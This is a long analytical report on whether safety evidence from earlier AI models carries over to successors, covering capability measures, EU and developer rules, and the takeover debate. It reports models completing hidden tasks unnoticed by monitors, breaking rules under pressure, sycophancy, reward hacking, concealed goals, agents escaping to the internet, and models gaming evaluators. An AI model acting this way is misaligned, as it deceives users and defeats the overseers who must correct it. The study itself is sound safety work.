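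METR (2026) assessed Mythos 5.1, released in September, mainly from information supplied by Anthropic (scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member) and from background knowledge of trends and of what previous models could do. It supplemented this with its own tests, carried out during ten working days of access. In its system card, Anthropic rated the risk from automated research as low, partly because the model's abilities were in line with trends, and cited METR's findings as agreeing. That agreement is weaker support than it would be from an assessor with its own evidence, because METR and Anthropic relied on much of the same data and on the same trend.

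Models now also score as high as Anthropic's own tests allow, and its most concrete research tasks no longer register gains. In November, METR staff reached a similar conclusion about public models in general. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. Once models reach the top of a test, evaluators can't use it to argue that a model is safe because it lacks a dangerous ability, or to measure how much more capable the next model is.

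METR assessed the August Risk Report's treatment of automated research in November, after Anthropic had shown it a private version and extensive confidential data. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thinks those models may plausibly have already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Such a threshold is useful only if somebody can tell when a model crosses it, and months later two organisations with access to the data could not be sure whether these models had.

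The trend may also be steepening because models now help to build their successors. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises a second METR report from the same day. RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up its own development. METR's central estimate is that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (the range is roughly 1.3 to 3 times), and it attributes most of the acceleration to AI doing AI research. At double speed, three months between releases bring as much progress as six months used to, so a model can be on the recent trend and far above the older one.

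Outsiders can't check the estimate in detail. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations anyway. METR (2026) judged the next model, Claude Mythos 5.2, substantially better than Fable 5.1 at tasks with checkable answers, but thought it probably couldn't fully automate AI research.

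### Measuring the size of a jump

All of these judgements need a measure of how far one model is from another. Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, is the easiest to write into a rule because a developer can count it. But it works as a measure of capability only while methods stay roughly the same. If better methods make training four times as efficient, a developer can get the benefit of a run four times as large without using more compute, and a rule that applies only when compute quadruples would not apply.

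Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in December 2026 that recent gains in capability have come mainly from algorithmic progress. He said in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10^26 operations, a threshold found in some AI laws. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) considered this bad news for proposed international agreements that rely on monitoring large computing clusters. A commenter pointed out that Kaplan's claim covers only most of the models, so the largest may have used more.

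Kaplan's article was a response to another proposed measure. Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI had suggested that companies agree on limits based partly on pre-training loss, a measure of how badly a network predicts text before fine-tuning. Loss reflects better methods as well as more compute, but it leaves out everything that reinforcement learning adds afterwards. The Japanese news site oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) reproduces Kaplan's examples, which set the loss beside Anthropic's combined index of capability:

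| Model | Pre-training loss (lower is better) | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

Measured by loss, o1 was no better than GPT-4o, and GPT-4.5 was the strongest of the four models. On the index, however, o1 scores more than 15 points above GPT-4o, and GPT-4.5 scores well below o3. Kaplan also warns that developers could shift the loss figure by changing how they train or measure, and that a limit on loss might push them towards more reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous.

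A combined index uses many benchmarks at once. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes the method, item response theory, which gives each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D on the same scale. In its simplest form, the expected score is

1 / (1 + e^(D − C)).

A model four units below a benchmark's difficulty scores about 2%, a model two units below scores 12%, and a model at that difficulty scores 50%. Two equal gains in capability therefore raise the score by 10 points and then by 38. An index of several benchmarks can show steady progress that a single hard test would barely show until late, if some of the benchmarks are neither too easy nor too hard for the latest models.

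But an average can hide a jump in one skill. For example, Anthropic's Model 2 scored barely higher than Mythos 5 on the company's index but was far better at substituting for its researchers. For a safety method whose reliability depends on one ability, such as a monitor that a model might learn to evade, a measure of that ability is more useful than the general index.

Task length is measured in a unit that people understand, but it too requires tasks that the newest models sometimes fail, and METR had too few of those for Mythos 5. The measures also disagree about how much progress has sped up. Epoch AI found a 90% acceleration in its index in April 2024 and a 40% acceleration in METR's task lengths in October 2024. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested competing curves on data they had not been fitted to and found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four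 measures.

Lewis's objection applies to all of these scales. Nobody has shown that a point on a benchmark or an index always represents the same amount of extra capability, the way a degree Celsius always represents the same amount of extra heat. Suppose that three successive models can manage tasks of one hour, four hours and sixteen hours. The two gains are equal if measured in doublings, so there has been no jump, but the second gain is four times the first if measured in hours. A developer's promise of extra scrutiny after a jump therefore means little unless the developer specifies the scale.

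## Rules that approve a new model by comparison with its predecessor

Regulators and developers have written rules that depend on how much a new model differs from an old one. If the two are similar enough, the developer may skip some checks or rely on an earlier assessment. Few of these rules include a scale for measuring the difference, so someone has to judge each time what counts as "similar enough."

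The most detailed rule comes from the EU, whose AI Act places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risks", which are far-reaching risks specific to the most capable models. Companies can show that they are meeting these duties by following the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) or in another way. The Code's safety and security chapter applies only to what the Commission calls the "small number of providers of the most advanced models". They must consider at least four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of human control over a model, large-scale cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Before releasing a model, a company that has signed the Code assesses these risks, decides whether they are acceptable, adds safeguards if they are not, and reports to the EU's AI Office.

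### The EU's "similarly safe or safer" models

The Code lightens some of this work for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a safe reference model. The company makes the comparison separately for each risk, so a new model might qualify for manipulation but not for cyberattacks. A model can serve as the reference if:

1. it was on the market before the chapter came out in July 2025, or it went through the full assessment with an acceptable result and the AI Office has the report;
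2. the company can see enough of its design, capabilities, tendencies and safeguards, which the Code takes for granted for a company's own models;
3. there are no other reasonable grounds to believe that the risk is unacceptable.

The new model then counts as similarly safe or safer if:

1. the company has looked for risks and does not reasonably foresee a materially different way for the new model to cause the harm;
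2. the new model scores no higher than the reference on any of the relevant "light-weight" benchmarks, within a negligible margin of error, although the company may disregard minor gains that don't materially increase the risk;
3. the company knows of no difference in design, capabilities, tendencies, access to tools or safeguards that it could reasonably foresee materially increasing the risk, and has no other reasonable grounds to think the risk has grown.

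If the company lacks information about the reference model or its measurements are imprecise, it must allow a wide enough safety margin. A model that qualifies frees the company from four duties:

| Duty | Other models | Similarly safe or safer models |
|---|---|---|
| Have independent evaluators test the model | Yes, unless the company searches and finds none who are qualified | No |
| Give outside evaluators free access after release | Yes | No |
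| Send the AI Office an updated report at least every six months | Yes, for the company's most capable models | No, if the model qualifies for every risk identified |
| Publish a summary of the report | Yes, where this helps to assess or reduce the risk | No |

The company must still assess the model itself, report serious incidents, and explain to the AI Office how both models meet the conditions.

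The benchmark condition excludes most new flagships, because developers usually release a flagship when it does better than the last one. The rule therefore mostly helps smaller models, cheaper versions and minor updates. This avoids the weakest form of the argument from past models, which is that a much stronger model is safe because weak models had clean records.

But equal benchmark scores don't guarantee equal behaviour. The Code's benchmark condition mainly covers capability, while the condition on known differences covers tendencies. A company cannot know of a difference that nobody has looked for. For example, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, it did not know that its scoring software had received some of the model's reasoning during training.

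The Code is most lenient towards older models. A company can use one of its models from before July 2025 as a reference without having assessed it under the Code, as long as there are no reasonable grounds for concern. The company can therefore rely on the model's track record without showing that anyone would have noticed a fault. Lee and colleagues found the same gap in research on safety cases.

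The exemptions also remove outside evaluators, who are among those most likely to find a hidden fault that the new model shares with the reference model. The case for the exemptions is that qualified evaluators are scarce, and their time is better spent on a new flagship than on a weaker relative of a model they have already tested. This argument is good only when somebody tested the reference model thoroughly, and a model can qualify as a reference by its age alone.

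When a reference model loses its status, the company has six months to find another or to do the work it skipped. Anthropic went from Opus 4.6 to Mythos 5 in about four months, so a new generation could arrive before the company had done either for the old one. Another provision reduces this problem by making a serious incident involving a similar model a ground for updating the report within a reasonable time.

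The Code does not say whether a model approved by comparison can become the reference for the next one. If it can, small gains could add up to a large one, much as they could under the moving baseline in Anthropic's February list of limits.

### When developers look again

Developers' own policies mostly cover cases where a new model differs enough from its predecessors to need a new analysis. Under version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, adopted in February 2026, Anthropic publishes a risk report on all its public models every three to six months. If it releases a model between reports that is "significantly more capable" than any in the latest one, it must publish a discussion of how that model's capabilities and tendencies change the analysis. For a model used only inside the company, it must do this within 30 days of deciding that the model poses significant extra risks.

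Anthropic refined this rule in May 2026. Under the version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in force since July, the company compares a new model with every model whose risks it has analysed publicly, including in a system card. A model well ahead of everything in the last risk report may therefore need no new analysis if a system card has already covered a similar model. The rule still guards against drift, because a model that isn't analysed doesn't join the baseline, so the next model is compared with the same older models.

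The policy gives no number for "significantly", and Anthropic makes the judgement itself. Its first policy, from 2023, set a numerical safety margin, equal to a sixfold increase in scale. In its log of policy changes, Anthropic (2026) admits that some of its tests were not designed to establish that margin and that it could not confidently predict one with its techniques.

For public models, the trigger also depends only on capability. The rule as worded would not require an analysis if a developer trained an equally capable successor in a riskier way, as Anthropic did when it left out the exercises that taught one version of Mythos 5 to respect limits. For internal models, the July policy compares risks, so a worse tendency can count even without a gain in capability. Anthropic does more than the policy requires, publishing a system card with every release that discusses how the model affects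 the latest risk report.

These comparisons seldom need outside approval. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the policy requires an independent review only if a model is "highly capable", which GovAI calls a very high bar, and Anthropic considers its report significantly redacted. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, has also been able to request an independent review since April 2026.

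The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires a full assessment of every frontier model the company plans to release. An incremental update needs one only if its capabilities rise significantly and unexpectedly. An existing model needs a new assessment if a change in how people can use it means the old report no longer reasonably applies.

Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, aimed for new tests after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. The September 2025 framework instead calls for another assessment when a later version of a model has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better. Like Anthropic's rule for public models, this largely leaves the developer to decide whether to reassess a model when its behaviour changes but its capabilities don't.

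### Keeping Fable 5's safeguards for Fable 5.1

Anthropic's system card of 1 September 2026 includes such a comparison. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are the same network. Anyone can use Fable 5.1, which has extra safeguards against dangerous work in biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos 5.1 is for vetted users. Anthropic decided to keep Fable 5's biological safeguards for Fable 5.1.

Anthropic's policy has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the lower threshold if it can significantly help people who have basic technical training produce a known weapon. It crosses the higher threshold if it can replace the few world-leading specialists whom a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon.

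Anthropic could not be certain that Mythos 5.1 had crossed the lower threshold, but it had already treated generally less capable models as if they had, so it applied the same protections to Mythos 5.1. This inference is fairly safe, since new models usually keep their predecessors' abilities.

The judgement on the higher threshold is less secure, because it relies on the new model sharing its predecessor's weaknesses. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 did not significantly improve on the failings that had kept Mythos 5 below the threshold, such as a lack of original ideas and poor strategic judgement. Biology experts who had tested both models rated the new one no higher than the old one. They gave its help a median score of 2 on a scale from 0 to 4, where 4 means help comparable to a world-leading expert's. No expert had yet given any model a 4.

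Other results were less reassuring. In a defensive exercise, five biologists each worked with a language model specialist to plan how to protect a crop from an engineered disease. The graders could not reliably distinguish plant disease specialists' plans from general microbiologists' plans. On a test of predicting and designing RNA sequences, Mythos 5.1 matched top performers in the US job market. Anthropic held its judgement "with some uncertainty" and kept wider restrictions on biological research than it had applied to Opus 5.

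Similar models can also be hard to rank. On a set of virology questions with images, Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58, Mythos 5 scored 0.59, and Opus 5 scored 0.55. An older implementation of the same test had reversed the order of the last two, with Mythos 5 at 0.56 and Opus 5 at 0.59. Anthropic regards these differences as meaningless. Under a rule like the EU's, which depends on whether a new model's scores exceed the old one's, the choice of implementation could determine the result unless the company allows a wide enough margin.

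Anthropic used this comparison to keep protections in place, which makes some errors less harmful. If Mythos 5.1 is weaker in biology than Anthropic thinks, the safeguards block some harmless work unnecessarily. If it is much stronger, the old safeguards may be inadequate, so the decision still depends on the gain being modest. Anthropic changed Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards for Fable 5.1, which lets all users look for vulnerabilities in source code, although the underlying model is at least as good at hacking as Mythos 5.

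OpenAI has used comparisons between models both to carry safeguards over and to justify omitting a system card. When it released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, it kept largely the same safeguards as for GPT-5 and continued to treat the model as highly capable in biology and chemistry. It released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card, saying that the model was not a frontier model.

### Updating a risk report claim by claim

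The September system card also applies the August risk report to Mythos 5.1. Anthropic reviewed the report's claims and concluded that most still held. Its evidence about the new model's alignment was somewhat weaker than it had been for Mythos 5, because staff had used Mythos 5.1 for less time.

The claim that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities needed the most attention. On LinuxArena, a test of whether a model can carry out a hidden task without a monitor noticing, Mythos 5.1 did 1.6 to 2.1 times as well as Mythos Preview. Anthropic replied that its monitoring had improved too, since it now used Opus 4.8 as its main offline monitor in place of Opus 4.6. It therefore compared each model against the monitor of its own time:

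| Model and monitor | Hidden task unnoticed, reasoning on | Hidden task unnoticed, reasoning off |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview against Opus 4.6 | 15% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 against Opus 4.8 | 13.9% | 22% |

Anthropic did not believe that Mythos 5.1 was significantly better than Mythos Preview at undermining its oversight, and left the claim in place. It makes sense to compare each model together with its monitor, because the risk depends on both. But with reasoning off, the newer model completed the hidden task without being caught nearly 50% more often than the older one. Anthropic had not decided beforehand how large an increase it would accept.

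Its index of general capability also gave little evidence on whether Mythos 5.1 was "significantly more capable". Mythos 5.1 scored 162.0 (95% interval 158.2 to 169.0) and Mythos 5 scored 159.5 (156.3 to 165.5), but the intervals overlap for most of their length.

### Nine pairs on the same scenarios

All these rules are more useful if safety tends to carry over from one model to the next. The benchmark from Li and colleagues is one of the few direct tests of this. It runs an older and a newer model from each of nine product families through the same 40 scenarios, which put models under pressure to meet a target by breaking rules.

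| Models | Runs with a violation | Change in points | Average severity (0 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 → 4.20 | 40.0% → 62.8% | +22.8 | 1.56 → 2.56 |
| GPT-5.1 → 5.5 | 6.3% → 21.2% | +14.9 | 0.39 → 0.71 |
| Qwen 3-30B → 3.6-27B | 39.2% → 43.8% | +4.5 | 1.76 → 1.67 |
| Kimi K2 0905 → K2.6 | 32.5% → 33.8% | +1.2 | 1.47 → 1.34 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 → 4.7 | 1.3% → 0.0% | −1.3 | 0.07 → 0.01 |
| GLM 4.6 → 5.1 | 30.4% → 25.0% | −5.4 | 1.96 → 0.92 |
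| MiniMax M2 → M2.7 | 42.5% → 35.9% | −6.6 | 1.68 → 1.37 |
| Qwen 3-Max → 3.6-Max-Preview | 35.4% → 28.8% | −6.7 | 1.49 → 1.18 |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro → 3.1 Pro | 55.6% → 43.8% | −11.8 | 2.35 → 1.82 |

The violation rate fell in five families and rose in four, but only the changes for Grok and GPT were clearly larger than sampling noise. On average, the rate rose by about 1.3 points. Average severity also fell clearly in the GLM, MiniMax and Gemini families, although the drop in their number of violations was not clear.

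If seven of nine successors count as no worse than their predecessors, Laplace's rule puts the chance that the next one is no worse at 8/11, or 73%. That estimate is probably too high, because a test with 40 scenarios can miss a moderate rise in the rate. GPT had one of the lowest rates among the older models and still got clearly worse.

Each scenario comes in two versions that differ only in the user's instructions. The user insists that the model reach a target in one version and merely describes the target as desirable in the other. GPT-5.5 broke the rules more often in the milder version (25.0% of runs, compared with 17.5%). Li and colleagues suggest that a direct order may resemble the requests that models are trained to refuse, while softer pressure does not. A developer who tested a successor only with explicit demands could therefore underestimate how often it breaks the rules.

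Testing whether GPT-5.5 understood the rules would not have revealed the problem either. When the researchers later asked it to judge its own 17 violations, it classified 14 as unethical.

### How the benchmark decides what is a violation

The judges are the newest Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok models in the study. Each reads the full record of a run and gives it a score from 0 to 5. Scores up to 2 cover safe or merely careless behaviour, and scores of 3 or more mean the model intentionally broke a rule to reach its target. The result for each run is the median of the judges' scores, excluding any score a judge gave to its own run.

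At least three of the four judges agreed in 96.5% of runs on whether there was a violation. If the researchers had let the judges score themselves, the verdict would have changed in only 6 of 318 runs. But no human checked the scores, and agreement between language models is weaker evidence than agreement between unrelated judges, because the models may share blind spots.

Nearly half of the scenarios concern healthcare and drug trials. The models worked through a text-only command line. They were set to choose their most probable responses, so the results don't show how much a model's behaviour varies between attempts. Even Claude Opus 4.7, which had no failures, could have a failure rate of up to 8.8% across scenarios of this kind, at 95% confidence.

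The results are evidence against the habit of trusting a stronger model because the previous one in its family behaved well. They don't refute the EU's stricter rule, because a successor that clearly beats its predecessor on the relevant benchmarks would not qualify for the exemptions.

### Other comparisons between generations

Developers' own comparisons also show mixed results. OpenAI reported in April 2025 that its reasoning model o3 gave false answers to 33% of questions in a test about public figures, compared with 16% for its predecessor, o1.

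When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it described the level of misaligned behaviour in Mythos 5 as low and "similar to that of Opus 4.8". Three months later, in a simulated hacking exercise that Anthropic ran after its cyber incidents, Mythos 5 did severe harm about twice as often as Opus 4.8. The launch assessment averaged over many kinds of behaviour and included no test like this exercise.

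Whether a new model passes can depend on which predecessor it is compared with. In Anthropic's automated audit, Mythos 5.1 behaved better overall than Mythos 5 but slightly worse than Opus 5. It was less likely than earlier models to ignore explicit constraints or to falsely claim to have finished a task. But it was also less honest under pressure than recent Claude models, and it gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often. Judging whether such a model is "similarly safe or safer" requires deciding which of these differences matter most.

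### The GPT-4o update that passed its checks

Comparison rules relax requirements most for minor updates to a model already in use. The sycophantic version of GPT-4o, which OpenAI withdrew in April 2025, was such an update.

According to OpenAI's account of the episode, its automated tests measured performance in mathematics, coding and conversation, as well as personality and general usefulness. The safety tests mainly covered direct harm from malicious users and answers to high-stakes questions, such as those about suicide or health. OpenAI compared the reactions of the small number of users in the trial with those of people who still had the old version.

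That trial compared the successor directly with its predecessor, and the successor did well because users seemed to like it. Flattery is pleasant in the short run, so a comparison based on users' reactions could favour a more flattering model, even though flattery was the fault OpenAI needed to catch.

The EU's conditions might not have caught the update either. The Code did not yet exist, and flattery is not one of its four named risks, though it lists public mental health among the things companies should consider. The update had no obvious dangerous new ability, and no test had shown a harmful difference in its behaviour. But OpenAI knew it had added a reward signal based on users' ratings, so the result would have depended on whether staff could reasonably have foreseen the effect. Expert testers had also felt that something was off, which was a reason to investigate.

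OpenAI finished rolling out the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it was clear that the model was misbehaving, and staff changed its system prompt that night to limit the damage. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. The old model's record had a simpler use here, because OpenAI could return to a version whose behaviour it knew.

Afterwards, OpenAI announced that staff would explicitly approve a model's behaviour before each launch. Problems with personality, reliability, deception or hallucination could now block a release, even if the evidence was testers' impressions and the measured results were good. The company also planned to add sycophancy tests, give more weight to hands-on testing, let volunteers try some updates early, and announce even subtle changes. A sycophancy test can catch a repeat of the same fault, and letting testers' impressions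 stop a launch could also catch faults that no test covers yet.

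## Whether past models can tell us about a model able to take over

OpenAI could withdraw its sycophantic update within days because the model had no way to prevent that. No model so far has been able to stop people from retraining it, restricting it or switching it off when they noticed a fault. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue that a safety method's record on such models can't establish that the method will work on the first model able to defeat human control.

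In a Toronto lecture quoted in *Driverless* (Wells, 2026), Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center, defined takeover as a situation in which AI systems pursuing their own goals "call the shots". On his definition, anyone who tried to stop them, including the US president, would be as ineffective as a private citizen trying to stop the US military.

### Four claims inside the objection

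Yudkowsky (2022), in *AGI ruin*, lists 43 reasons to expect disaster from artificial general intelligence. The central one is that developers must get alignment right on the "first critical try", because failure with a model able to take over would kill everyone. *AGI ruin* accepts that people can learn a good deal from weaker systems beforehand, and that with unlimited retries they would eventually find methods that work. In their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares likewise distinguish models too weak to take over from models capable enough that they must never try.

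The objection combines four claims, and only one of them needs a sudden jump in capability.

No past model has had a real chance to take over, so we have no record of a model declining one. *AGI ruin* argues that a model will first seriously consider taking over when it fully expects to succeed. However slowly capabilities grow, some model will be the first in that position. Gradual progress does expose models to smaller temptations, such as a chance to collect someone's credentials, and the cyber incidents of 2026 showed how models respond to some of them.

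A model with unwanted long-term goals does best to behave well until it can take over, so its clean record before then is worthless as evidence. This can happen even if capabilities improve gradually, though it is then less likely to go unnoticed because, as Anthropic argues, less careful models should fail visibly first. How much that helps depends on how much more capable a model must be to take over than to hide its goals reliably. If the gap is large, researchers can study only models that hide their goals badly, but their methods must work on all the models that can hide their goals reliably and can't yet take over. When models are just short of hiding their goals reliably, researchers will catch some and miss others, so they can't tell whether a fix removed the bad goal or only made the model better at hiding it.

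If a safety method fails on a model able to take over, there is no second attempt, whether AI progress is fast or slow. This makes the failure permanent, but it doesn't affect how likely the first attempt is to fail.

*AGI ruin* predicts fast gains that break many of the conditions for safety at once. Soares called a related idea the "sharp left turn". The reasoning is that a model's false beliefs get corrected when its predictions fail, but nothing similar corrects goals that match the developer's wishes in training and differ elsewhere. Skills should therefore carry over to new situations better than good goals do. Yudkowsky's main evidence is human evolution, which selected people for passing on their genes and produced a species that invented contraception. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the speed of such gains with the board game Go, in which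 AI went within a year from never beating the weakest human professionals to never losing to the best.

### The replies

In his 2022 reply to Yudkowsky's list, Christiano agreed that the first critical try has to succeed, but argued that people can learn from the experiments and failures that come before it. If progress is gradual, milder versions of the dangerous failures should appear while people can still recover from them. However, he had warned in a 2016 essay, reprinted in *Prosaic AI alignment* (Morgan S, 2026), that people might build very capable AI without learning anything that made it easier to align.

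The machine learning researcher Quintin Pope disputes the analogy with evolution. For most of human history, nearly everything a person learned died with them, because genes can't store it. Culture removed that bottleneck, and human abilities then grew far faster than natural selection could respond. Pope argues that this explains the human jump, and that AI training has no such bottleneck, because the process that gives a network its skills also shapes its behaviour directly. His argument removes much of the support for a sudden break, which *AGI ruin* itself bases on "one data point". It is weaker if models come to do the research and pass their discoveries on to their successors, since that could cause sudden growth again. It does not affect the other three claims.

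A third, empirical reply is that more capable models have mostly been easier to work with, and methods developed on weak models have often worked better on strong ones. Recent Claude models fit this pattern only in part. Claude Mythos Preview was much less deceptive than Opus 4.6, but its successor Mythos 5 was far more reckless than either in hacking exercises. A method can also get worse with scale for ordinary reasons. If an imperfect grader determines the rewards in training, a model that is better at exploiting the grader's flaws can earn higher scores while its real performance falls. A model that was hiding its goals would also seem easier to work with.

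### What Christiano says in 2026

Christiano is the best-known defender of learning from gradual progress, and he has become much more worried. In September, Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, estimated the chance of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% within a year and 15% within three. When Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, asked him again in November, he said the risk over the next year looked "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk". The two answers are closer than they sound, because 4% differs from 10% by a factor of 2.5 and from 1% by a factor of four. He put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if developers don't slow down. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, summarizes Christiano's view as a 50% chance of disaster if developers press ahead as fast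 as possible.

Christiano thinks that once AI can do all AI research, six months might bring more progress in algorithms than the nearly ten years since the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models. His older argument depends on there being time between a failure and the next model for people to find the cause, devise a remedy and check it, so a warning that comes only a few weeks before the model it concerns is of little use.

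Christiano wrote that public evidence from recent incidents suggests that training agents to maximise reward could lead them to undermine human control, and that this is no longer just a theoretical possibility. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) lists many of the same events, including agents that broke loose inside OpenAI in May and reached the internet. So relevant failures did appear before a model able to take over, as Christiano had expected, but they don't settle whether the remedies will hold on a far stronger model. According to Patel's summary of the interview, Christiano expects better graders and fixes for reward hacking to help for the next few generations, but believes that no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine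 governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports his point that models already adjust their behaviour to what they believe an evaluator is looking for.

### Each model helps align the next

Patel describes the hope that AI itself will solve the problem during the period of rapid progress. In the usual version, people align one model, which helps align a slightly stronger one, and so on. No model has to supervise one vastly more capable than itself, and more skilled work becomes available for supervision as the job gets harder.

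Even a small risk at each step accumulates over many steps. If alignment has a 98% chance of surviving each step, and failures are independent, its chance of surviving ten steps is 0.98^10, or about 82%. Over 35 steps, the chance falls to about 49%.

Failures at different steps are probably not independent. Successive models share training methods, learn from their predecessors' transcripts and are monitored by those predecessors, so one flaw could affect several of them. But dependence has a limited effect on the chance that the whole chain succeeds. If each of ten steps has a 2% chance of failing, the chain succeeds 98% of the time when the failures always occur together. That falls to 80% when they never occur together, because their chances then add up to 20%. Every other pattern of dependence gives a result between these two.

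The 98% matters much more, and a record could hardly establish it. Under Laplace's rule of succession, it would take 48 generations without a failure to justify 98% confidence in the next one. The figure may also change from step to step. If the chance of failure starts at 2% and rises by two percentage points at each step, all ten steps succeed only 31% of the time.

People disagree about whether the steps will get harder. The gap between each new model and its supervisor grows if measured in hours of task length, but stays roughly constant if measured in doublings. As Lewis's objection implies, there is no agreed way to choose between the two scales. The problems may also differ in kind. Learning to stop models from inventing facts doesn't make a supervisor better at stopping them from flattering users. Software security is a discouraging comparison, because new features keep opening holes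 as engineers patch old ones.

On the other hand, the calculation assumes that no failure can be corrected. If people caught half of the failures in time and repeated the step, the chain of ten would succeed about 90% of the time. But a misaligned model working on its successor might be able to prevent this by giving the successor its own goals and leaving any takeover to a later generation. The irrecoverable mistake would then happen before any model was able to take over, possibly without anyone noticing. A developer who waits for signs of takeover ability before becoming strict could be too late.

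The whole chain also depends on the first model being aligned. A model that has never caused a catastrophe may be aligned or may only be weak, and its record would look the same either way. If there is a 70% chance that the first model is aligned (an illustrative figure), the chain's 82% falls to 57%. The incidents of 2026 are a reason for caution. A model with the biased reasoning that Anthropic found in Mythos 5 could be too quick to conclude that its successor is safe, even without intending to deceive.

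### Only the easy versions so far

In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, considers most current models "pretty well aligned". But he does not trust this favourable record, arguing that developers have met only the easy versions of the problem.

One difficulty is supervising a system smarter than its supervisors. Hubinger wrote in November 2025 that this problem had not really begun, because people could still read a transcript and judge whether the model had done something wrong. The other is making sure that a model behaves well for the right reasons, so that it also behaves well in situations nobody can check. Developers have run into failures of this kind, but they could detect them because the models wrote their bad reasoning in the chain of thought and researchers could provoke the behaviour with invented scenarios.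 Methods that fix such visible faults have not yet been shown to work on hidden ones.

In early 2024, Hubinger had assigned probabilities to three ways in which a catastrophe could arise:

| Source of the misalignment | Chance of catastrophe, as estimated in 2024 |
|---|---|
| Pre-training alone | 5–10% |
| Reinforcement learning that brings out a bad character the model already contains | 10–15% |
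| Large amounts of reinforcement learning on long tasks in the real world | 20–25% |

He has since lowered the first to 1–5%, because much larger models trained only to predict text have still not developed goals of their own. That record was a good reason to lower it because it came from the process he was worried about. The third remains his greatest concern, and in 2025 there was little experience with it. Running a business for profit over many months, for instance, rewards a model for gathering resources and influence and for staying in operation.

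Hubinger expects that developers will eventually have to "one-shot" alignment, meaning they will need confidence in a training process whose results they can't reliably check. He suspects that the strongest evidence will come from trying the process beforehand on models that researchers have deliberately misaligned. Relying on that evidence also means inferring from past models, and Anthropic already had to discount such experiments when it assessed Mythos Preview.

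### From safe situations to dangerous ones

Carlsmith (2025), in *Giving AIs safe motivations*, restates the problem without assuming a single moment of crisis. A situation is dangerous if the model has a real option to go rogue and succeed. Developers can't test how the model would behave there without running the risk they want to exclude, so they have to infer it from how the model behaves in safe situations. Carlsmith calls this "generalization without room for mistakes".

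Such inferences can sometimes be sound. Carlsmith is confident that his best friend would not kill him, though the friend has never had a good opportunity, and engineers landed people on the Moon on the first attempt. The model also has to be safe only in the situations it will actually face, not in every conceivable one. Each new set of dangerous options is another test that allows no mistakes, but passing the first is meaningful evidence about the approach, and the model that passed can help with the next.

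Carlsmith gives an example of how to study the leap safely. Throughout training, a model has access to a button that would give it more computing power, and it learns to do its work without pressing it. Researchers want to know whether the model will still leave the button alone when it first talks to fans of the Miami Dolphins, an American football team, who were left out of training. They can learn a good deal by also leaving out fans of several other teams and checking whether the model behaves properly with each group. If it does, nothing about the Dolphins suggests that the model would behave differently with their fans.

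A real chance of power may differ from the other cases more than one group of fans differs from another. To reduce the difference, Carlsmith recommends that developers make a model more capable while it has no dangerous options, test it thoroughly at its new level, and only then give it more freedom. He compares this to giving a kind and honest person an opportunity to kill you and take your money, which is safer if you haven't first given them a drug that transforms their mind. Separating these steps would greatly weaken the claim about a sudden break, because the jump in capability would happen before the model had dangerous options. The separation gets harder as models improve, since a model that is good enough at persuasion or hacking may have dangerous options in almost any test.

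The method also fails if the model is only pretending to be safe. Carlsmith thinks ruling this out is the hardest part and is "very worried" about it. Researchers can stage fake opportunities to go rogue, but a sufficiently capable model may recognise them and wait for a real one.

### Whether good results can count in favour

In an online exchange in August 2026, one participant proposed testing whether alignment methods carry over by asking whether researchers, given several years and only GPT-4o to experiment on, could have found a technique that would have stopped OpenAI's much stronger models from attacking Hugging Face. Another replied that past evidence can show that a method does not carry over, but never that it does, because that claim includes models that don't exist yet.

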